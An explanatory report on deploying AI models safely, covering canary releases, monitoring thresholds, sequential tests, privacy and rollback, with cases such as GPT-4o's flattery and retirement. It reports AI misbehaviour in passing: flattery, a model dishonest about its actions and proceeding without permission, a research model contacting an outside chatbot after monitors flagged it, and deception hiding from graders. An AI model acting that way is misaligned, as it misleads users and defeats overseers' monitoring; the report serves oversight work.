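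The A/B test failed because OpenAI had trained the model to win users' approval and then used their approval to judge it. The test measured thumbs-up ratings, which of two replies users preferred, and patterns of use. If people enjoy flattery, all of these can improve as a model becomes more flattering.

A canary can detect a fault only if the developer compares a measure that shows it. Suppose, as an invented example, that users approve of 70 per cent of plain replies and 80 per cent of flattering ones, and an update raises the share of flattering replies from 2 to 20 per cent. Approval rises from 70.2 to 72 per cent. With 100,000 rated replies in each group, that gain is almost nine times its standard error. A larger canary would only make the developer more certain that the update was good, because the fault itself raises approval.

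Relying on short-term feedback may have made the problem worse. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on such feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who likes ChatGPT's praise at first may be tired of it within days, or may have left a job because of it.

Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' judgment. This is easier to say in hindsight, because experienced testers presumably feel that something is off about many updates that turn out fine, and a company that gave every tester a veto might release very little. But OpenAI could have asked the testers what felt off, written a rough grader for it, and run that grader on both groups in the A/B test. If flattery had doubled from a rate like 2 per cent, about 1,100 conversations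 in each group would probably have been enough to detect it.

OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when it has only qualitative evidence and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to announce subtle updates, which it had not done in April. OpenAI seems to have kept to some of this. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's October release because the model was not always honest with users about what it had done and sometimes pushed ahead with a task without asking permission. In 2025, OpenAI had used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. It is less clear whether OpenAI would now block a model with good metrics because a few testers were uneasy about it.

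### Faults in Claude that users noticed first

Flattery pleased the users who tested it. In August 2025, Anthropic had the opposite problem, when users complained about Claude's answers and the company's own tests found nothing wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) blames three faults in the systems that run Claude, none of which involved a change to the model's weights:

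- From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer conversations. This affected about 0.8 per cent of the model's requests at first. A routine change to how Anthropic spread the load, on 29 August, made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
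- Also in late August, new code exposed a hidden compiler bug that sometimes made Claude discard the most probable next word.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and releases changes to a small canary group first, but none of these steps caught the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its test scores barely fell. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change. According to the company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), detailed user reports helped identify and isolate the bugs.

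The first fault was hard to find partly because its effect was diluted across all requests. When 0.8 per cent of requests went to the wrong servers, a doubling of the share of failed tasks on those servers from 5 to 10 per cent would have raised the overall rate by only 0.04 percentage points. The fault was much more obvious to some users, because the system tended to keep sending them to a wrong server once it had done so. Comparing results by type of server, as Google does by version, would have made the difference much easier to see. A canary that compares one set of weights with another may miss the fault entirely if both groups use the same faulty servers.

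An ordinary software test might have been better than any canary for the compiler bug, because choosing the most probable word has a right answer, unlike judging the quality of a reply. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check a piece of code against a known right answer.

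Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on its live systems, but similar problems recurred within a year. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes three changes that made its coding tool worse. One was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made it keep clearing the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff, many of whom had a different build from the public's. As with CrowdStrike's 21st input, the checks had not produced the condition that triggered the bug, in this case a break of more than an hour. Anthropic then promised gradual rollouts and longer waiting times for any change that might make Claude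 less capable, and said that more of its staff would use the public version.

### What a canary for an alignment property needs

A canary for an alignment property needs at least one measure that the developer did not train the model to improve. A grader that looks for flattery, the natural fix after GPT-4o, works only until someone uses it as a reward signal, because the model may then learn to flatter in ways the grader misses. A milder problem arises if a developer trains ten candidates and releases the one with the best grader score, since part of its lead may come from the grader's mistakes. Developers should probably keep one grader out of both training and selection and use it only for the canary. They can also measure what happens to users, for instance by asking people a month later whether they regret acting on the model's advice. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude showed that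 immediate ratings are a poor substitute.

The canary also has to last long enough. Google advises that a canary for a system that processes long jobs should run for at least as long as one job takes. For emotional dependence, the equivalent of a job might be two months of evening conversations. Developers will find it hard to fit such long canaries between updates. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks, and Google strongly advises against running more than one canary at a time. One compromise is to release the new model widely after a short canary but keep a small random group on the old one for several months. This gives the developer a control group for slow effects, although most users will already be using the new model by the time it has results.

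People who notice a problem that nobody is measuring need a way to stop the rollout. A named person should have the authority to pause it when testers or users report a problem, and the pause should last until someone has turned the report into a question and checked it in both groups. Testers could also compare the two versions without knowing which is which, which would help separate real faults from a dislike of anything new. Users' complaints become much more useful if the developer automatically records which version each person had. Because the groups are random, a clear excess of complaints from the canary group is evidence against the new version, even before anyone knows what the complaints have in common. Engineers could count them without reading private conversations. This would have helped Anthropic, which knew complaints were rising but had no clear way to connect them with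 its recent changes.

### Consent

People can reasonably object that a canary is an experiment on users who never agreed to it. OpenAI did not announce the April update, so many users could not have known that their chatbot had changed, and the people in the earlier A/B test presumably knew no more. Terms of service often allow this kind of testing, but few people read them. The objection is stronger for alignment properties than for response times, because a flattering chatbot may lead someone to stop taking medicine they need, which is much worse than waiting a few extra seconds for a web page.

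The usual reply is that releasing the model to everyone also exposes people without their consent, and exposes far more of them. Google points out that a release to everyone at once exposes every user to its defects. A canary with 1 per cent of users for eight weeks involves as much use as about 13 hours of general release. The flattering version of GPT-4o was in general use for about three days. A one-week canary at 1 per cent would have involved roughly a fortieth of that exposure, but it would have prevented the general exposure only if someone had been measuring flattery.

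This reply is a good argument for choosing a canary over a full release, but a weaker one for releasing the model at all, or for not telling users about it. If a developer has specific reasons to think that a version may be harmful, it should investigate them before releasing it to anyone, as OpenAI could have done with its testers' doubts. The reply also considers only total harm, whereas a long canary concentrates harm on a few people, and someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot over eight weeks is no better off because few others used it.

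After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase for users who opt in. Using volunteers solves the consent problem, but they are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most people and perhaps more forgiving of it. Randomly assigning them to the old or new version would give a fair comparison, but only for people like them. A developer could instead tell all its users that it tests new versions, let them decline, and randomly assign the rest without telling them which version they have. Fewer people would decline than would fail to volunteer, so the groups should be closer to the public. Users also wouldn't know whether they had the new model, so that knowledge couldn't affect their behaviour.

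Children are a harder case because leaving them out of the canary protects them only while it runs. The first evidence about how the model treats them then comes from general release, when far more of them are using it. Google also describes a technique called teeing, in which engineers send copies of live requests to the new version and discard its replies. With suitable privacy protections, a developer could use teeing to check how the model answers teenagers before any teenager sees an answer. Teeing can't show how teenagers would respond to those answers, and for that a small trial with the agreement of the teenagers and their parents seems better than a secret canary or no trial.

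## Monitoring thresholds and the actions they trigger

Kayenta can roll back a bad canary automatically because engineers decided beforehand which score counts as bad. A developer that tracks a model's honesty or flattery after release also has to decide beforehand which scores count as bad and who will act on them.

A monitoring threshold is a value of a tracked measure, fixed in advance, at which a stated action follows. A usable one has five parts, shown here for an invented limit on harassment:

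| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Replies that a grader flags as harassment and a reviewer confirms, per 100,000 |
| Value | 20 |
| Period | Any seven days in a row, checked daily |
| Action | Stop giving the model to more users, and decide within 24 hours whether to roll back |
| Person | The safety manager on duty, or a named deputy |

A dashboard shows only the measure and perhaps the period. An engineer who sees harassment at 26 may assume it was a bad week and mention it at Thursday's meeting, without breaking any rule. Under the threshold in the table, the safety manager has one day to decide, and everyone knows who is responsible if no decision is made.

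A monitoring plan can easily omit who is responsible for acting on an alert. In the workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST, one participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) tell hospitals that detecting a decline in a model is not enough, and that managers should name who is accountable for finding its cause. OpenAI's research model that contacted an outside chatbot kept working long after monitors had detected it.

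### Choosing the value

Whether a limit on hateful content in ChatGPT triggers action depends heavily on where the limit is set. In Williams and colleagues' data, the rate of hateful content per 100,000 replies was 11.4 for GPT-5, 38.0 for GPT-5.1, 17.8 for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4. A fixed limit of 40 would never have triggered, while a limit of 20 would have triggered for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. A rule that no model may exceed its predecessor's rate by more than half would have flagged the same two models. But that rule allows gradual increases to accumulate, and four successive increases of just under half would multiply the rate by almost five.

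A developer could also base the limit on its own forecast from deployment simulation. For GPT-5.4, a limit at 1.5 times the forecast would have triggered for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, too many for anyone to take each alarm seriously. A limit at three times the forecast would have triggered for three: extremism, emotional dependence and calculator hacking. The higher limit seems much more useful, although it would have missed the rise in fabricated facts to 2.5 times the forecast.

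Setting these values takes judgement as well as data. The developer has to decide how much of the misbehaviour is tolerable and how much harm an unnecessary response would do, since a false alarm may take a good model away from its users for days. The limit should also be lower than the rate the developer can't accept, because the harm continues while people confirm the alarm and respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also recommends safety margins, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

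### Three real cases among a hundred false alarms

Suppose a model misbehaves in 3 of every 100,000 conversations, and a grader catches 90 per cent of these cases while wrongly flagging only 0.1 per cent of the other conversations. In 100,000 conversations, the grader produces about 3 true alarms and 100 false ones.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general formula. If $\theta$ is the true rate, $q_1$ the share of real cases that the grader flags, and $q_0$ the share of harmless conversations that it leaves alone, the flagged rate is

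$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

A threshold on the flagged rate would be nearly useless here, because if the misbehaviour doubled, the number of flags would rise only from about 103 to 105. The developer would need about 22 million conversations per group to detect the doubling, according to the earlier formula for comparing two groups. If the grader made no mistakes, about 780,000 per group would be enough.

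The usual remedy is to have a person or a stronger model check whatever the grader flags. Kellogg and colleagues recommend this arrangement for hospitals, with cheap automatic screening of everything and human review of the flagged cases. Suppose the reviewer confirms 95 per cent of the real cases and mistakenly confirms 2 per cent of the harmless ones:

| Per 100,000 conversations | Real cases | Harmless conversations | Share that are real |
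|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 3 | 99,997 | 0.003% |
| Flagged by the grader | 2.7 | 100 | 2.6% |
| Confirmed by the reviewer | 2.6 | 2 | 56% |

The developer could now detect a doubling with about 1.4 million conversations in each group. This assumes that the reviewer doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the grader. If both are the same model with different instructions, they probably share some mistakes.

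Human review of every flag is practical for a canary but not for a whole service. On the example service with 10 million conversations a day, a canary with 1 per cent of traffic would produce about 100 flags a day. At five minutes each, one person could read them in a long working day. At full traffic, reading them all would take more than 850 hours a day, so the developer would have to use a model as the reviewer or check only a sample.

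A grader can miss most cases of misbehaviour, and review can't recover the ones it misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model that judged the work of customer-facing transaction agents and found that it caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. In one data set it flagged nothing. The paper concludes that a flag rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate. A developer can guard against this by regularly slipping known cases of misbehaviour into the grader's queue, and should set a threshold for how many it catches.

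Statisticians can also solve the formula for $\theta$ and correct the flagged rate for the grader's errors, which they estimate from conversations that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this, and it should work well for common behaviour such as flattery. For rare behaviour, a small error in the estimated share of harmless conversations that the grader flags can make the corrected rate badly wrong. In the example, if the developer believes this share is 0.1 per cent but it is really 0.11 per cent, the corrected rate is 14 per 100,000 instead of 3. If the share is really 0.09 per cent, the corrected rate is negative. People would have to label nearly 400,000 harmless conversations to estimate the share to within 0.01 percentage points.

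The next model might also need a new set of labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one set across models assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on all of them. A new model that writes more persuasively could well break that assumption.

### Checking every day

Checking the data every day increases the chance of a false alarm, even if the grader is perfect. Suppose a developer raises an alarm whenever the difference so far would have less than a 5 per cent chance of arising by luck. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 per cent after ten evenly spaced checks and about 25 per cent after twenty. If the checks never end, a false alarm is practically certain.

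Checking less often is a poor solution, because users keep encountering any real fault between checks. Silva and Kulldorff compared methods for monitoring vaccines and drugs and concluded that testers should run the test whenever new data arrive. The developer needs a test that limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, as *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) requires of a valid monitor.

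Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, published a test of this kind. The developer names an acceptable rate $p_0$ and a bad rate $p_1$. After each conversation, it calculates how many times more probable the data so far would be at the bad rate than at the acceptable one. This number is the likelihood ratio. For rare failures, with $x$ failures in $n$ conversations, its logarithm is very nearly

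$$x\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} - n(p_1-p_0).$$

Each failure raises this score, and each clean conversation lowers it slightly. The developer raises an alarm when the score reaches an upper boundary and accepts the lower rate when it falls to a lower boundary. If $\alpha$ is the tolerable chance of a false alarm and $\beta$ the tolerable chance of missing the bad rate, the boundaries are approximately

$$\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} \quad\text{and}\quad \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

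With $\alpha$ at 5 per cent and $\beta$ at 10 per cent, the thresholds for the log-likelihood ratio are 2.89 and −2.25. The developer keeps collecting data while the ratio stays between them. If the true rate is one of the two being tested, no other test with the same error probabilities needs fewer observations on average.

Suppose the acceptable rate is 10 confirmed failures per 100,000 conversations, the bad rate is 20, and a canary collects 100,000 conversations a day. Each failure adds 0.69 to the score and each day's traffic subtracts 10. If there are 9 failures on the first day, the score is −3.8, and the developer can already accept the lower rate. A worse model might produce these results:

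| Day | Failures that day | Failures so far | Expected so far at the acceptable rate | Wald's score (alarm at 2.89) | maxSPRT score (alarm at 4.14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 10 | −0.99 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 17 | 30 | 20 | 0.79 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 19 | 49 | 30 | 3.96 | 5.04 |

The last column is for a later version of the test, made for vaccines. Wald's test depends heavily on the bad rate the developer chooses. If the developer had chosen 50 per 100,000 and the true rate was 15, the score would probably have fallen below the lower boundary on the first day, and the developer would have accepted a model that failed 50% more often than it should. Wald's test also stops once it accepts the lower rate, so it would not detect behaviour that got worse a month later.

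The maximized sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT, avoids naming a bad rate. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, describe how the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, uses it in weekly checks of health records. At each check, the test uses whichever raised rate fits the data best. With $c$ events so far and $\mu$ expected at the normal rate, the score is

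$$(\mu - c) + c\ln\frac{c}{\mu}$$

when $c$ is greater than $\mu$, and zero otherwise. The test has only an upper boundary, which the monitors calculate before they start, and it runs until $\mu$ reaches a limit that they have also set. In the table that limit is 300 expected failures, or 30 days.

Unless a minimum number of events is set, maxSPRT can raise an alarm after just one. If monitoring is set to end at 20 expected events, a single event triggers the alarm if it happens when only about 0.01 events were expected. Kulldorff and Silva found it better to require at least three to six events. Requiring six allows a lower boundary, so if the true risk is double the baseline, the chance of detecting it rises from 92 to 95 per cent and the alarm comes slightly sooner on average. A developer shouldn't apply that minimum to catastrophic failures, where one confirmed case is reason enough to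 act.

Software companies already use tests of this type. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how Netflix checks its canaries continuously and stops bad ones automatically. A model developer has to monitor more measures, though. With 20 independent measures and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. Dividing the 5 per cent equally among the measures would bring the total back to about 5 per cent, but it would also raise Wald's upper boundary from 2.89 to 5.89, so real problems would take about twice as long to detect.

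### When the normal rate changes

The maxSPRT score in the table depends on the developer knowing how many failures to expect. If users start having more quarrelsome conversations and failures go from 10 to 13 a day as a result, the score rises by about 0.41 a day and crosses the alarm line after about ten days, even though the model hasn't changed.

This is a realistic worry, given how much rates drifted within single deployments in Williams and colleagues' data. For the median kind of misbehaviour, that drift was larger than the change from one model to the next. Above the 75th percentile, the change between models was larger. OpenAI changed its system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, so some of the drift may come from those changes and not from users.

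A fixed limit close to the normal rate will therefore trigger when traffic changes, and a limit high enough to avoid this will catch only the largest changes in a model. The Vaccine Safety Datalink had a similar problem during its development. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* recounts that a newer whooping cough vaccine seemed to carry a higher risk of seizures than the one it replaced, though earlier trials had led researchers to expect the opposite. Recorded seizure rates had risen over the years, most likely because data collection had improved, and this made the newer vaccine look worse.

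A control group on the old model solves much of this problem, because a change in traffic affects both groups. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) shows how a developer can keep comparing the two groups as failures come in.

If two equal groups of users have equally good models, the next failure is as likely to come from one group as from the other, however heavy the traffic. If the new model fails twice as often, two-thirds of failures will come from its group. The developer can run Wald's test on this share without knowing the normal failure rate. After 40 failures from the new model and 20 from the old, the score is 3.4, enough for an alarm. The method assumes that a change in traffic multiplies both models' failure rates by the same factor. It also assumes that the groups are the size the developer thinks they are, so Lindon and Malek provide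 a test for that.

A developer still needs a fixed limit alongside the comparison with the old model, because harm matters even if the old model would have caused it too, and because the two checks trigger different actions. If the new model is worse than the old one, rolling back helps. If both models' rates have doubled, perhaps because a new kind of scam is spreading, rolling back achieves nothing, and the developer has to tighten its filters or restrict a feature instead.

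### What practitioners told NIST

The broadest account of current practice is Rao and colleagues' report, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 participants in NIST's AI Consortium, along with 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and the papers' findings by theme, which produced six categories of monitoring:

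| Category | Question | A difficulty that participants or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Setting baselines and detecting drift |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across many servers |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and of high quality? | Monitoring flattery and similar design patterns |
| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
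| Compliance | Does it follow the rules that apply to it? | Organisations that don't look for breaches of their own terms |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harm spread too thinly to notice in any one person |

The report collects opinions and does not count how many companies have working thresholds. The workshops took place more than a year and a half ago, and developers have changed a good deal since then. Still, participants asked for some of the parts of a threshold described above, including baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. One said the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear.

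The categories also separate alignment properties that belong together. Flattery comes under human factors and deception under security, so a company that gave each category to a different team might have nobody responsible for its model's honesty.

Deceptive behaviour is a particular problem for thresholds because it can lower the measured rate, for example when signs of deception stop appearing in the reasoning that graders read. A developer should therefore investigate a sudden unexplained fall in the rate as well as a rise. A second threshold, set below the normal rate, could require someone to audit the grader.

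Poor sharing of incidents makes rare problems harder to detect. According to Rao and colleagues, the field has no central place to report incidents, and participants are unsure where to report problems with a model's behaviour rather than ordinary security flaws. If three companies use the same model and each sees two similar incidents, none reaches a threshold of three, though together they have six. The Vaccine Safety Datalink combined data from eight health plans every week in its first study of this kind, according to *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events*. AI companies have less reason to cooperate, because an incident report may expose them to lawsuits or help a competitor.

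### Privacy and what may be logged

All these measures require a person or a model to read users' conversations. In the grader example, 100 of the 103 conversations sent to the reviewer are harmless. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, human reviewers would read about 10,000 harmless conversations daily to find 270 real cases. If a model did the reviewing and people saw only the cases it confirmed, they would read about 200 harmless conversations a day. Better graders therefore protect privacy as well as making thresholds more accurate.

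Some conversations are off limits. Williams and colleagues, for instance, had to leave out ChatGPT's Temporary Chats. People may well choose a temporary chat for their most sensitive questions, so a threshold based on the remaining traffic could miss misbehaviour in the conversations where it matters most. Rao and colleagues report that developers may have promised business customers not to share their information, and that activity logs can contain personal data that the law forbids sharing without consent. Even with names removed, the times and details of activity can sometimes still identify someone.

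A developer can run the grader automatically inside its own systems, record only the date, model version and label, and delete the text. These records are enough for Wald's test and for a comparison with a control group, but no one can then check a doubtful flag or regrade the conversation with a better grader. Slow effects are harder to measure, because the developer has to connect one person's conversations over several weeks. For these, studying a group of users who have explicitly agreed to closer study seems better than following everyone.

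Deletion also affects the statistics. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* warns that sequential tests assume that the data behind earlier checks stay the same. If users delete conversations, or the developer regrades earlier ones with a new grader, the totals change after the test has used them. The simplest solution is probably to freeze each day's counts when the developer first grades that day's conversations, and to start a new test when it changes the grader.

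### Limits that become targets or move

Developers can meet a threshold without improving the model. Participants in the NIST workshops raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to control it. Training a model against its own grader can cause this, but so can a change in the service's traffic. Suppose a service with 10 million conversations a day has 22 confirmed cases of harassment per 100,000 conversations, against a limit of 20. If the company adds 2 million short, harassment-free requests a day to rewrite emails, the rate falls to about 18, even though the same number of people experience harassment.

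The other way is to loosen the limit when the number gets close to it. A manager who faces losing a popular model will find reasons why 20 was always too strict, and some may be good ones, because the original limit was partly a guess.

Publishing the threshold before release doesn't prevent either of these, but it lets others see when a company moves the limit, which discourages moving it. The published version should specify the population as well as the value, so that adding email requests would count as a change. A private threshold may be stricter, since companies will be cautious about what they promise in public, but it is also much easier to abandon.

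Developers also need a way to make honest changes, because graders improve and some limits turn out to be badly chosen. They could record the date and reason for each change, and the value of the measure at the time, in a public log like the one Williams and colleagues kept for their forecasts. A sensible rule would let a developer tighten a limit immediately but loosen it only from the next release. A developer replacing a grader could run the old and new ones together for a month, so that everyone can see how much of any improvement comes from the new grader.

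A published threshold means little if only the company can see the measurements. If the company also published weekly counts for each threshold, outsiders could notice when one had been crossed and ask what the company did about it, though they would still have to trust the company's grader. An outside auditor could run a separate grader on a random sample inside the company's systems and take away only the totals. This would protect users' privacy and keep the auditor's grader out of the model's training. The auditor would need permission to publish disagreements without the company's approval, and a company is more likely to grant that permission before release than when its model crosses a threshold.

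## Rollback commitments and what can be undone

In the harassment example, crossing the limit gave the safety manager 24 hours to decide whether to roll back, which means returning users to an earlier version or withdrawing access. With a rollback commitment, the company goes further and promises before release to roll back under stated conditions. The commitment's value depends on how much a rollback can still repair by the time it happens, and on whether the company will carry it out when the model is popular.

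### What a developer can take back

A developer can reverse a release at several levels:

| What the developer reverses | How | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Restore the old instructions | Tendencies that come from training |
| A feature, such as memory | Switch it off | Whatever it has stored, until someone deletes it |
| Model version | Send users back to the old weights | Files, code and memories that the new version wrote |
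| Access | Close the service to some or all users | Users' need for it |
| Public weights | Take down the download page | Every copy that someone has already made |

A developer can also withdraw a model from only one kind of conversation. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. A developer that finds a fault in how its model handles such conversations could use the same mechanism to send them to a safer model without changing other conversations.

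None of this undoes what has already happened outside the service. CrowdStrike's quick withdrawal of its faulty file didn't restart the crashed computers, and withdrawing a chatbot doesn't restore the job of a user who resigned on its advice. Other companies may have trained models on the faulty model's outputs, a practice called distillation. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI looks for accounts that do this after release. Closing an account, however, doesn't change a model already trained on the outputs.

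A rollback plan should therefore include a way to find and tell the people a fault affected. This conflicts with the privacy measure of deleting conversations and keeping only the labels. As a compromise, the developer could keep an encrypted link from each flagged conversation to its user for a few months, and be allowed to open it only to send a warning.

### Failures before the reversal

Suppose a model fails in a share $r$ of conversations, the service handles $T$ conversations a day, and the new version gets a share $s$ of them. If the developer takes $d$ days to detect the fault and another $v$ days to reverse it, the number of failures by then is

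$$H = r \times T \times s \times (d+v).$$

A fault that causes 3 failures per 100,000 conversations produces 300 failures a day at full traffic of 10 million conversations a day. If the fault takes two days to detect and one to reverse, the total is 900. At a stage with 1 per cent of traffic, the total would be nine.

| Change | Failures at full traffic | Failures at 1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
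| None | 900 | 9 |
| Half the failure rate | 450 | 4.5 |
| Detection in one day instead of two | 600 | 6 |
| Reversal in one hour instead of a day | 613 | 6.1 |

Halving the failure rate probably takes the most resources of these changes, because it means training a better model. Before general release, the share of traffic is by far the easiest thing to reduce, since a hundredfold cut requires little from the developer except time. After general release, shortening reversal time is probably the best use of effort, because a developer can prepare a fast rollback without knowing what will go wrong, whereas faster detection requires a grader that tests for the right behaviour.

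The small stage's hundredfold advantage depends on detection taking two days in both cases. If an automatic alarm is instead triggered by six confirmed failures, it comes after two days at the small stage, which has three failures a day, and after about half an hour at full traffic. If the reversal still takes a day, total failures are 306 at full traffic and nine at 1 per cent. Six failures occur before detection in both cases, so the small stage's advantage comes entirely from fewer failures during the reversal.

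The formula counts failures without weighting them by severity, so an invented tool result counts as much as a deleted database. It also leaves out later consequences, such as someone acting in June on bad advice given in May. If even one case of a failure would be too many, a fast rollback does not justify accepting the first case, though it can prevent a second.

### Stopping a research job and withdrawing a product

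OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. The system tracks training, evaluation, data processing and other jobs that use a model on the company's research computers.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how a halt works. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it either raises an alert or itself pauses the job by sending the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests model output, the servers check whether it still has permission and refuse the request. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the servers store recent permissions for a short time, a delay OpenAI is trying to remove. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse every request from the jobs it covers.

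If a developer could withdraw a product that fast, about 0.1 failures would occur during the reversal in the example instead of 300. But stopping a research job mostly leaves some researchers with an unfinished experiment, while a product with a billion users needs a replacement. The developer has to load the old version onto enough servers to carry the traffic. The old version has to work with memories and files that the new one wrote, and agents may be halfway through a task, such as moving a company's records from one database to another. Refusing all requests whenever the control system fails would also be a poor default for a service that hospitals use.

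凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's public service runs on a more centralised system that already has its own way of taking models down. Switching a model off may therefore be quick, but restoring the previous version took OpenAI about 24 hours in April 2025.

The 35 seconds also start only once a person or a monitor has decided to intervene. When a research model contacted an outside chatbot in September 2026, most of the delay came after a person had begun to check. A faster switch would have shortened only whatever part of that time people spent carrying out the decision.

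### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI has tried twice to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users' protests show how difficult withdrawing a model can be. OpenAI first tried on 7 August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. GPT-4o had then been the default model for 451 days, by Wu's count. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because paying customers asked it to, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

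In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts that used the hashtag #Keep4o over nine days in August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for instance as a friend, and about 13 per cent described depending on it for work. One person who used it in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Posts that described the change as taking away users' choice were more likely to protest in terms of rights. Grief also extended beyond English speakers, and a Japanese user in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wrote of having "cried all morning".

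These posts are good evidence of why people protested, but they are not a reliable way to estimate how many users minded. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. Wu collected many more, 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, but like Lai found them by searching for the hashtag, which people who didn't object to the change had little reason to use.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, or around half a million people if the total was close to the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. This time OpenAI went ahead, explaining that it had since improved the personality of its newer models and given users more control over their warmth.

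A safety rollback soon after launch should be much easier than either retirement, because it returns people to a model they were using until recently. Withdrawing the new model gets harder as people come to rely on it. If a developer finds after a year that its model encourages dependence, for example, it will have to withdraw the model from people who already depend on it. This is a further reason to look for slow effects in a small group first.

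Some faults also make a model harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. Wu notes that OpenAI has described GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. When the company restored GPT-4o, it gave users back a model it considered worse in this respect. Letting people choose was a reasonable response to a change made without notice, but a company that withdrew a model over a serious fault would face the same pressure to restore it.

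### What makes a promise credible

Before launch, a promise to roll back costs nothing. Keeping it later may cost a great deal. Let $C$ be the cost of the rollback to the developer, $P$ the penalty for breaking the promise, in fines or lost trust, and $L$ the part of the continuing harm that the developer would have to pay for. A developer that considers only its own costs will keep the promise if

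$$C < P + L.$$

It can make the promise more credible by raising $P$ or lowering $C$ in advance.

A fixed trigger raises $P$, because outsiders can tell when the developer has broken its word. After the August protests, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future retirement of GPT-4o, ITPro reports. Users got 15 days' notice. Nobody can show that this broke the promise, because "plenty" is a matter of opinion, but people could have checked a promise of 30 days.

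OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, contains a much firmer rule for research. Teams must pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert about it was false. A product team could adopt the same rule with a longer deadline.

Keeping the old version running lowers $C$. A developer that already keeps a small random group on the old model as a control has to do almost nothing extra, because the old model keeps working and the engineers stay familiar with it. OpenAI lets organisations turn on some older models for a limited transition period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Models retired from ChatGPT can also remain available to outside developers, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains for GPT-5.1. But the preserved version has to be the right one. Wu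 found that the latest fixed version of GPT-4o open to outside developers dates from November 2024, although OpenAI kept changing the model in ChatGPT after that. Outsiders therefore can't compare a new model with the GPT-4o that people protested about.

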